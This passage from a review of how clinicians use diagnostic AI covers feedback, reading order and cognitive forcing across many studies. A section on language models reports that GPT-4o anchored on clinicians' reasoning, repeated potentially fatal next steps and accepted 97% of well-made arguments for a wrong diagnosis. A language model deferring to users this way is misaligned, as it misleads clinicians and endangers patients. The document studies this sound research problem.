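The radiologists' opinion of the AI did not improve after the feedback. Their average rating of its accuracy went from 2.4 to 2.1 out of 5, and their trust in it from 3 to 2.5, although it had outperformed nearly all of them. With only eight radiologists, this is weak evidence of a real fall. In their comments, they complained of particular failures, such as poor performance in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. They may have remembered these failures better than a table of totals.

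Combining the radiologists' opinions improved accuracy more than the feedback did. In the first round, a majority vote of the eight AI-assisted readers was right on 55 of the 75 scans, three more than the AI. Chen and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test drew samples of 400 from the results on 75 scans, which makes both scores look more precise than they are. In the second round, the vote was right on one fewer scan than the AI. Voting can beat an AI because it removes mistakes that only a few readers make, even if no reader gets better at judging the AI's advice. However, it requires eight radiologists to read every scan.

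### How many disagreements it takes to learn

Experience teaches slowly because only disagreements show whether a clinician should give way. Suppose that the AI is right in 70% of her disagreements with it, and that she wants to distinguish this from 50%, where she would do equally well by keeping her own answer. By the usual statistical standard, she should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of disagreements she needs is then:

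[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. She needs 47 disagreements in which she later learns whether she or the AI was right. If they disagree on one patient in ten, she has to see about 470 patients.

| AI right in | Resolved disagreements needed | Patients, if 10% are disputed | Patients, if 30% are disputed |
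|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of disagreements | 194 | 1,940 | 647 |
| 70% of disagreements | 47 | 470 | 157 |
| 80% of disagreements | 20 | 200 | 67 |

In the experiments, clinicians disagreed with the AI in more than one in ten cases. The prostate radiologists initially disagreed with it in 30% of readings, and the clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did so in 38%. The share is probably much lower in a screening clinic, where most scans are plainly normal.

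The prostate AI was right in 60% of its disagreements with radiologists. At that rate, each radiologist would have needed about 194 disagreements to establish that the AI was better, but the feedback page summarised about 23.

A clinician can act on a rough tally of who was right before she has statistical proof. If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, it will be right in at least five of the first nine about 90% of the time, so the tally will usually show correctly which of them is right more often. But an overall tally can't show whether the AI is better on one scanner than on another, or for one disease than for another. For that, she needs a separate set of disagreements for each scanner or disease.

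A hospital can learn faster by pooling its radiologists' results. Ten radiologists who each read 47 scans would together supply the 470 patients in the example. But the pooled figure would compare the AI with the average radiologist, so the best of the ten might wrongly conclude that she should defer to the AI.

The AI's accuracy may also change while a clinician is collecting evidence about it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) warns that feedback from one set of cases can be unreliable when later cases differ. In the prostate study, the AI was right on 70% of the repeated scans and 82% of the new ones, so radiologists who had memorised its first-round accuracy of 69% would have underestimated it. A software update could make earlier experience even less relevant.

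Researchers have seldom studied how clinicians learn from repeated use of AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with experience.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. Researchers could compare clinicians who have used the AI for months with others using it for the first time that day, to see what experience had changed. They could then also randomise feedback to test whether it helps clinicians learn faster.

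### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

Physicians can fail to learn when to doubt an AI even when they get immediate feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

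The AI's labels were useless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in either group in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
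| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the physicians still tended to believe that the drug worked better for those the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

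The physicians' own treatment choices had distorted the evidence. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would give the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and about 17 of the 30 others. In the first group 19 patients would recover, and in the second 14 would. If she noticed only which group did better, the AI would seem to be right, but the first group did better because she had treated more of its patients. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

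In the second experiment, the physician also had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but left only six or seven of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave more doses to the "low sensitivity" group also rated the drug as more effective for that group. This correlation fits the explanation but cannot prove it.

The physicians had some reason to trust the labels. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, the physicians knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested, and in ordinary practice doctors are right to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Sixty patients may not be enough evidence to reject a label that a physician has grounds to believe.

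The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. On average, they had seen the outcomes of about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, whose recovery rates differed only by chance. But no comparison group saw the labels without learning the outcomes, so the feedback may have weakened the physicians' trust without removing it.

Diagnostic feedback can be easier to interpret than treatment outcomes. A biopsy shows whether the AI was right about a patient, whereas a recovery does not show whether the patient was sensitive to the drug. We therefore can't infer much from the experiments about how clinicians would respond to a clear record of diagnostic errors. Distorted evidence is still a problem in diagnosis, because clinicians' decisions also determine which diagnoses are checked.

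### When nobody finds out who was right

A radiologist who suspects cancer when the AI does not can order a biopsy and learn the answer. When only the AI suspects cancer, she may send the patient home without finding out whether it was right. She will then discover many of the AI's missed cancers but few of her own. In the first round of the prostate study, the radiologists dismissed 65 of the AI's alarms about patients they had judged free of significant cancer, and 17 of those patients had it. Chen and colleagues could count these mistakes only because every patient had already had a biopsy.

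Clinicians may also take a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right, as Staal and colleagues note people often do. Feedback is commonly missing in emergency medicine, where doctors soon hand their patients over to others. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* reports that access to patient outcomes varies widely between specialties and workplaces, and that clinicians often do not know how their decisions affected patients' health.

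This can be misleading. Suppose an AI flags 100 patients whom a radiologist would have cleared, and 20 of them have cancer. She orders biopsies for the 30 who look most worrying, and 12 of them have cancer. She sends the other 70 home, including 8 with cancer.

From the biopsies, she would conclude that the AI is right in 40% of these disputes, although the true figure is 20%. If none of the other 8 patients came back to her, she would also think she was right about all 70. Seeing more patients would not correct either overestimate, because the feedback from each new group would be skewed in the same way.

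A radiologist may not learn until years later whether she was right to send a patient home. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a mammogram from an experiment. Researchers used three years of follow-up imaging to confirm that the mammogram was normal. By then, a radiologist is unlikely to remember why she rejected an AI alarm, and her hospital may have replaced the AI program.

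Research data have the same gap. The public collection of prostate scans that Chen and colleagues used had biopsy results for only 1,001 of its 1,500 cases. They sensibly tested the radiologists only on patients with biopsy results. But doctors usually order biopsies when something looks suspicious, so these patients may differ from those in an ordinary clinic.

A hospital could reduce the bias by checking a random sample of the alarms that its radiologists dismissed. In the invented example, further tests on 35 of the 70 patients sent home would find about 4 cancers, if the tests missed none. The hospital could then estimate that about 8 of the 70 had cancer, and that the AI was right in about 20 of the 100 disputes. However, about 31 people without cancer would have tests that their radiologist had thought unnecessary.

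## Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer

Besides informing clinicians about the AI through track records and feedback, a hospital can change when they see its answer. In commit-first reading, a clinician records a diagnosis, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes her diagnosis. In AI-first reading, she sees the AI's answer first and records a diagnosis only once.

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls an AI program a second reader if the radiologist turns it on after reading the scan, and a concurrent reader if its results are available throughout. Many approved products are second readers, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. Using a second reader counts as commit-first reading only if the radiologist must record an answer before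 turning the program on. Otherwise, she can turn it on after a glance at the scan, without having formed a firm opinion.

Both orders can lead to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to whichever answer came first. In AI-first reading, a radiologist who sees the AI's mark on the left lung may look there for reasons to agree and search the rest of the scan less carefully. In commit-first reading, she may anchor on her own answer, because changing "benign" after she has written it means reopening finished work and admitting a mistake. Committing first should therefore lower wrong-advice uptake, but it may also lower correct-advice uptake. It helps her tell good advice from bad only if most of the advice it makes her reject is wrong.

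### Veterinary radiologists who went first or second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing the AI's answers from the start with showing them only after radiologists had recorded their own. The 19 participants read animal X-rays for the pet-healthcare company Mars. Each judged whether 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 dog X-rays. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start. The other eight recorded all their answers for an X-ray, pressed a button to reveal the AI's answers, and could then revise their own.

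Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had already read the same X-rays, and the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. To make the task harder, they favoured X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed. Because some findings are hard to define, the researchers also ran a separate analysis of the findings on which they expected experts to agree, since the reference answers for these are the most reliable.

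| | AI-first | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the most reliable findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the most reliable findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays on which readers called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The commit-first readers rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. In 47 revisions they added a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew one it had not flagged.

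The clearest sign of anchoring on the AI comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. The AI is almost equally confident about a finding it rates at 58% and one it rates at 62%, but only the second gets a red triangle. AI-first readers reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Commit-first readers reported 25% and 40%, respectively. They had recorded their answers before seeing any triangles and changed few of them, so part of the jump in both groups probably reflects real differences between the findings. The larger jump in the AI-first group is hard to explain without the triangles.

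Anchoring seemed to affect mainly the less urgent findings. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need immediate care, AI-first readers reported it 76% of the time and commit-first readers 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have put more effort into conditions that could kill the animal.

The accuracy figures also give a rough estimate of how well the AI-first readers used the advice. The commit-first readers changed fewer than 1% of their answers, so their results are close to those of unaided readers. When the AI was right, commit-first readers were wrong on 6% of findings and AI-first readers on 4%, so seeing the AI early may have prevented about a third of these errors. When the AI was wrong, commit-first readers were right on 66% of findings and AI-first readers on 62%, so seeing the AI early may have turned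 about 6% of otherwise right answers into wrong ones. On this estimate, the AI-first readers had some ability to tell good advice from bad, and the commit-first readers lost most of the benefit of the advice by ignoring nearly all of it.

The estimate is fragile because it compares different people and the differences are small. The standard errors on the 62% and 66% are 2 and 4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Even the difference between 71% and 65% is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues used a significance level of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, and their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.07. Before analysing the results, they estimated only a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement that they expected. When the AI was right, AI-first readers did better only because they raised fewer false alarms, and they missed more of the findings that were present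 (11%, compared with 8%).

If we take the accuracy figures at face value, AI-first reading gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it gives better results overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right on 90% of findings, the net gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 points.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so committing first did not take longer. But the commit-first readers felt slowed down, rating the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. This may matter in a clinic, where staff can stop using a program that seems only to interrupt them. The radiologists also had only one image per animal and no medical history, and their answers did not affect treatment.

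### Physicians who consulted a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters when physicians read the AI's answer. They recruited 70 US physicians and used the same six cases, time limit and scoring as the trial by Goh and colleagues. The physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse the case, compare its view with the physician's, and criticise both, so the physicians didn't need to know how to write a good prompt.

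In the AI-first group, 27 physicians had the model's analysis before they wrote their answers. In the commit-first group, 43 physicians answered using their usual reference works, gave the model both the case and their answers, and then revised. Their first answers served as the comparison without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% |
| Commit-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

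The 90% reported for the AI alone in the abstract appears to be the median, given as 89.5% in the discussion. The physicians' scores are averages, so the right comparison is the AI's average of 87%. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, and neither differed significantly from it.

Both groups did far better than the physicians in the earlier trial, who gained only 2 points from GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned system, which is plausible, but the new participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The commit-first group's gain also includes any improvement the physicians would have made just by looking at their answers again.

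The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence they listed for and against each diagnosis.

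The 8.9 points deserve some caution. They come from one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also used a simple t-test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four, so the result looks more certain than it is. Besides order, the groups differed in how they got the model's comparison of the two opinions. It appeared automatically in the commit-first group, while AI-first physicians had to ask for it. Everett and colleagues call the study exploratory.

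The commit-first physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's answer. This shows that physicians can still benefit from advice after committing to a diagnosis. But the trial did not plant errors in the advice or report how often the model was right when a physician changed an answer, so it can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

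### When the model anchors on the clinician

A language model can also anchor on the clinician's answer. The researchers told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering what the physician had written, but they suspected from the transcripts that it had not done so.

To check whether the physician's answer influenced the model's supposedly independent list, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and counted how many of a physician's three initial diagnoses also appeared in that list. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the model had been given the physician's answer and in 3% when it had been given only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to dismiss as chance.

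This could explain part of the AI-first group's advantage. Those physicians received an independent second opinion, while the commit-first physicians often received their own ideas back with some additions. If so, that part of the advantage came from the model being given the commit-first physicians' answers, not from those physicians sticking to what they had recorded.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, tested eight language models at 21 settings on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case first without a clinician's input, then with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to reach its own conclusions. The reasoning was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a plausible imitation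 of an inexperienced clinician's, which omitted it.

When shown the expert's reasoning, models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When shown the inexperienced clinician's reasoning, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop varied widely: 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may therefore be less affected by the problem than the one in the trial.

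The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians grade the potential harm of the inexperienced clinician's proposed next steps. In at least one of 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could cause death. No clinician took part in these conversations, so the figures don't measure how clinicians would act on the models' advice.

The consequences for a clinician are easy to underestimate, because the AI's agreement looks like confirmation. The invented clinician is right in 75% of cases, her AI is right in 85%, and they disagree in 24 cases out of 100. Suppose that the AI now sees her answer first and adopts it in half of those disagreements, whether or not she is right. Its accuracy falls to 80%, and the cases in which both are wrong rise from 8 to 16.5. If she judges the advice as well as before, still taking 40% of correct advice and 20% of wrong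 advice, her accuracy rises from 75% to only 77.7%, instead of 80.4%, because the AI now disagrees with her half as often.

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the model lists its diagnoses before it receives the clinician's reasoning. The clinician can still record her own diagnosis before seeing that list. To keep the AI's opinion independent, software could store her diagnosis where the model cannot access it, send the model only the facts of the case, and then show her both answers. A program that analyses X-rays without receiving the radiologist's report already works this way.

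Arguing with the AI afterward can undo that independence. The researchers also had a simulated clinician dispute the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o accepted every argument for the correct diagnosis when it was wrong, but it also accepted 97% of well-made arguments for a wrong diagnosis when it was right. A physician who persuades GPT-4o therefore learns little about who was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 accepted about 27% of the arguments for the correct diagnosis and 6% or 7% of those for a wrong one.

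Another remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered the correct diagnoses lost after misleading input, and kept the benefit of expert input. Hospitals could build this statement into the software, though it would be safer to withhold the clinician's opinion until the model has produced its own diagnosis.

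### Experiments with other orders and other specialties

Two Italian experiments favour AI-first reading. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) had 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans, half commit-first and half AI-first, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 80%. For half of the scans in each order, a heatmap also showed which areas had supposedly influenced the AI. In the other experiment, 44 cardiologists and trainees read 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right on 70%. One group of 21 read commit-first, and a separate group of 23 read AI-first.

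| Readers | Unaided | Commit-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less specialised | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more specialised | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans with heatmap, less specialised | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans with heatmap, more specialised | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECGs, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

In each experiment, AI-first reading was significantly more accurate when averaged over all conditions. But for knee scans without a heatmap, committing first was as accurate or slightly more accurate. AI-first reading was more accurate only with a heatmap, which seems to have made commit-first readers less accurate. Each combination of order and heatmap covered only 60 scans per reader, and none of the direct comparisons between combinations was significant. The knee experiment is therefore weak evidence that order matters by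 itself.

The ECG results are more striking, perhaps implausibly so. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs. Novices who accepted all 14 correct answers would still have had to get about 43% of the other six right to reach 83%. Unaided novices were right on 45% of all the ECGs. If the two groups of novices were equally skilled, and the six ECGs were as hard as the rest, the AI-first group must have accepted nearly all the correct advice and almost none of the wrong advice. Clinicians in the other experiments were far worse at telling the two apart. A difference in skill between the groups may explain part of the result, since nobody measured how the AI-first group would have done without help.

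Cabitza and colleagues suggest that when a clinician sees the AI's answer first, it replaces her gut reaction and she is free to examine it critically, whereas a clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis defends it. They did not test this explanation. They still recommend commit-first reading when a hospital introduces an AI, and regularly for short periods afterwards, so that the hospital can detect automation bias and the loss of clinicians' skills.

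One experiment complicates the idea that recording a diagnosis first makes physicians less willing to change it. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormone-related disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's answers from the start.

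PULSE alone listed the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases. Specialists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's answer did so in 48% to 56% of cases, and those who saw its answer first did so in 45% to 60%. But the physicians who recorded a diagnosis first ended up closer to the AI. In 6% to 15% of their cases, either the physician or the AI was right but not both, compared with 12% to 37% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, had found more agreement when clinicians saw the AI's answer first.

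The difference may come from the task, since a veterinary radiologist can look again at a marked spot and dismiss it, while a physician who has failed to diagnose a rare disease may welcome a suggestion she had not considered. It may equally come from the participants, since the groups were tiny and had different mixes of experience. The measure also counts a physician and an AI as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they named different diseases. The result gives reason to doubt that reading order has the same effect everywhere, but it does not establish the opposite effect.

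### How often clinicians abandon a recorded answer

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments in which 314 medical professionals recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. They read knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and three kinds of endoscopy images. The AI was simulated and was about 80% accurate in most of the experiments. When it disagreed with them, clinicians kept their recorded diagnosis 72% of the time. This rate ranged from 56% for the spinal X-rays to 87% for the knee scans.

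The researchers measure automation bias and its opposite, *self-anchoring*, which leads clinicians to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. Estimated from the odds ratios reported for each bias, clinicians seem to have taken roughly a third of the correct advice and somewhat less than a fifth of the wrong advice. They could partly tell the two apart, but rejected most of the advice that would have helped them. The exact size of the benefit is unclear because the abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 2 percentage points and the main analysis reports 3.5. The pooled figures for the two biases also differ between the text and the table.

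The paper's own measure, "appropriate reliance", came to only 28%, but it understates how well clinicians used the AI. When a clinician and the AI agree on the right answer, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises. An expert who was already certain of the right answer therefore lowers the score.

The pooled analysis includes only commit-first readings, so it cannot show that recording an answer caused clinicians to keep it. They might have rejected just as much advice if they had seen it at the start. Two of the six sets of results are the commit-first halves of the knee and ECG experiments, so *Calibrating Reliance* partly reuses earlier evidence.

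How often clinicians accepted the AI's advice varied widely in other experiments where they recorded a diagnosis first. The German dermatologists took only 10% of the correct advice, while the clinicians who diagnosed ear diseases switched to the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements. Recording a diagnosis first evidently doesn't prevent a change of mind. Clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in themselves probably influence their decisions more than the procedure does.

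### When the AI gives the first opinion

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so an AI could replace one of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with mammograms from 220 women. Either the AI or one of five radiologists marked the suspicious areas. One of four other radiologists then saw the marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. The researchers chose at random whether to tell this second radiologist if the marks came from the AI or a radiologist.

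The second radiologists always saw another opinion first, so the experiment compares sources of advice, not reading orders. It does show whether people anchor more on an AI than on a colleague. Final decisions were 80.8% accurate after an AI opinion and 85.0% accurate after a human one. But the AI's opinions were only 74.0% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the first radiologists'. The second radiologists improved on the AI by almost 7 percentage points and on their colleagues by half a point.

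When the researchers accounted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI opinion. The second radiologists also corrected errors more often when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). They had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures beforehand, which may have made them suspicious of it.

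On 13 occasions, suspicion also led the second radiologist to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, roughly one in twelve of those it found. Nobody dismissed a cancer that a colleague had marked. The radiologists rejected more of the AI's advice than of a colleague's, whether it was right or wrong, and they benefited mainly because this AI raised so many false alarms. Some of its mistakes were also easy to recognise. The radiologists dismissed 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. The AI's errors may simply have been more obvious than a radiologist's, and comparing first opinions that are equally right or wrong does not rule this out.

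### When committing first is worth the cost

None of these experiments shows that recording a diagnosis first makes clinicians better at telling good advice from bad. The veterinary study came closest to testing this, and it found that committing first reduced the influence of all advice. Physicians using GPT-4 did about equally well overall in either order, but those who committed first may have done worse on the most important decisions. The knee, ECG and endocrinology results conflict. Chen and colleagues' prostate experiment introduced feedback when it changed the order, so it can't isolate the effect of order.

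A procedure that reduces the use of both correct and wrong advice can still be worthwhile if the AI is wrong often enough. The invented clinician and her AI disagree in 24 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 17 of those and she is right in 7. If committing first lowers her uptake of both correct and wrong advice by 0.1, she loses 1.7 correct answers per 100 cases and gains 0.7, so her accuracy falls by one percentage point. To break even, her uptake of wrong advice would have to fall about 2.4 times as far as her uptake of correct advice. At a hospital where the AI works poorly with the scanners, so that she is right in 17 disagreements and the AI in 7, the same 0.1 reduction would raise her accuracy by one point.

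The balance also depends on how much the errors harm patients. For example, the AI's typical mistake might send a patient for major surgery, while the clinician's leads only to another scan in three months. If an error caused by the AI does more than 2.4 times as much harm as one it could have prevented, the cautious order is better even with the more accurate AI.

Commit-first reading therefore makes most sense when a hospital has just installed an AI, has not checked it on its own patients, or has reason to think specialists outperform it. It makes less sense for a well-tested program that is more accurate than the people using it. Time may be the deciding factor in a busy department. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in reading time, and physicians in the GPT-4 trial took about a minute longer per case when they committed first, a difference that was not statistically significant.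 But *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that in several studies of older detection software, radiologists read faster with the marks visible throughout and performed only slightly worse. The order could also affect how jurors judge a radiologist's mistake.

The strongest argument for commit-first reading is that it produces the record a hospital needs to measure both uptake rates and to check whether its clinicians still read well without help. A random sample of cases is enough. Suppose a department reads 10,000 cases a year and has its clinicians commit first on a random tenth of them. At the rates in the invented example, the 1,000 recorded cases would include about 170 in which only the AI was right and about 70 in which only the clinician was. If the department later learned the true diagnoses, it could use these cases to estimate correct-advice uptake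 to within about 7 percentage points and wrong-advice uptake to within about 9.

The estimates would apply only when clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and clinicians might follow the AI more on the other 9,000 cases. But the sample would also show how often clinicians are right on their own and how often they, rather than the AI, are right when the two disagree. The department needs both figures to decide which order to use for the remaining cases.

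## Required checks before accepting or rejecting the advice

Unlike commit-first reading, which only makes the clinician record her own diagnosis, a required check makes her examine the AI's before she can accept or reject it. She has to answer a question about the advice, compare it with confirmed cases, or at least wait.

Required checks are a form of *cognitive forcing*, interrupting people at the moment of decision to prompt deliberate thought. Clinicians used the technique before diagnostic AI existed, through checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis, and requests to rule out an alternative. The theory is that people make most decisions by quick habit and reason carefully only when something interrupts them. A clinician might habitually trust a program that is usually right, or dismiss one that raises many false alarms, so an interruption could in principle reduce either error.

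### Laypeople and the meal photographs

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 American adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the simpler designs, participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

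| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still did far worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong. It also didn't raise their overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the photographs, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and 67% with forcing. Forcing apparently led them to reject some correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. With or without forcing, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion.

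Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Clinicians may therefore dislike the checks that work. Buçinca and colleagues also report that, on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace.

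Cognitive forcing does not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a later experiment (n = 373) in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Physicians who had to judge the AI's list

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested a check in which physicians had to say whether an AI program's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one. The 20 physicians, mostly in their thirties, had all worked in a Japanese university department that takes on hard-to-diagnose patients. Each read 20 cases based on real patients, who had answered the program's questions on a tablet in the waiting room. Each case came with the program's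 list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in ten of the 20 cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own, and half of them also had to complete the check.

Physicians who had to answer the question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small benefit and real harm are both possible.

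The physicians judged the list correctly only 61.5% of the time, mainly because they approved of too many lists.

| | Physician said the diagnosis was in the list | Physician said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| It was in the list (100 answers) | 87 | 13 |
| It was not in the list (100 answers) | 64 | 36 |

The question may even have encouraged trust. Physicians who had answered it said at the end that they expected the lists to be 72.5% accurate, compared with 45% for the others. With ten physicians in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

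Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they judged the list correctly, and 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that physicians might therefore diagnose better if they could judge the AI more precisely. But a physician who already knows the diagnosis can look for it in the list, which would produce the same pattern even if the question had no effect.

Suppose that a physician is asked whether each list contains the correct diagnosis, and that half of the lists do. She recognises the disease in 40 of 100 cases and judges those 40 lists correctly. In the other 60, she names the wrong disease and always answers that the list contains the correct diagnosis, which is true half the time. She therefore judges 70 lists correctly. She diagnoses 40 of those 70 cases correctly (57%) and none of the 30 whose lists she misjudges, although she would have made the same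 diagnoses without the question.

The quality of the list could also explain the association. A good list shows the physician the correct diagnosis, and physicians judged good lists correctly far more often than bad ones. The analysis adjusted for how common the disease was and how typical the symptoms were, but not for whether the list was right. Only the comparison between physicians with and without the question tests the question's effect, and it showed no benefit.

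Sakamoto and colleagues think the question may have been too general. They cite earlier research in which physicians benefited from more specific prompts, such as being asked where the inconsistencies lie.

### Physicians who compared X-rays with confirmed examples

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave physicians a way to check the AI's advice. If the AI diagnosed fluid around the lung, for example, the screen also showed four X-rays on which other physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. Physicians could compare the new X-ray with these four, but they were not required to.

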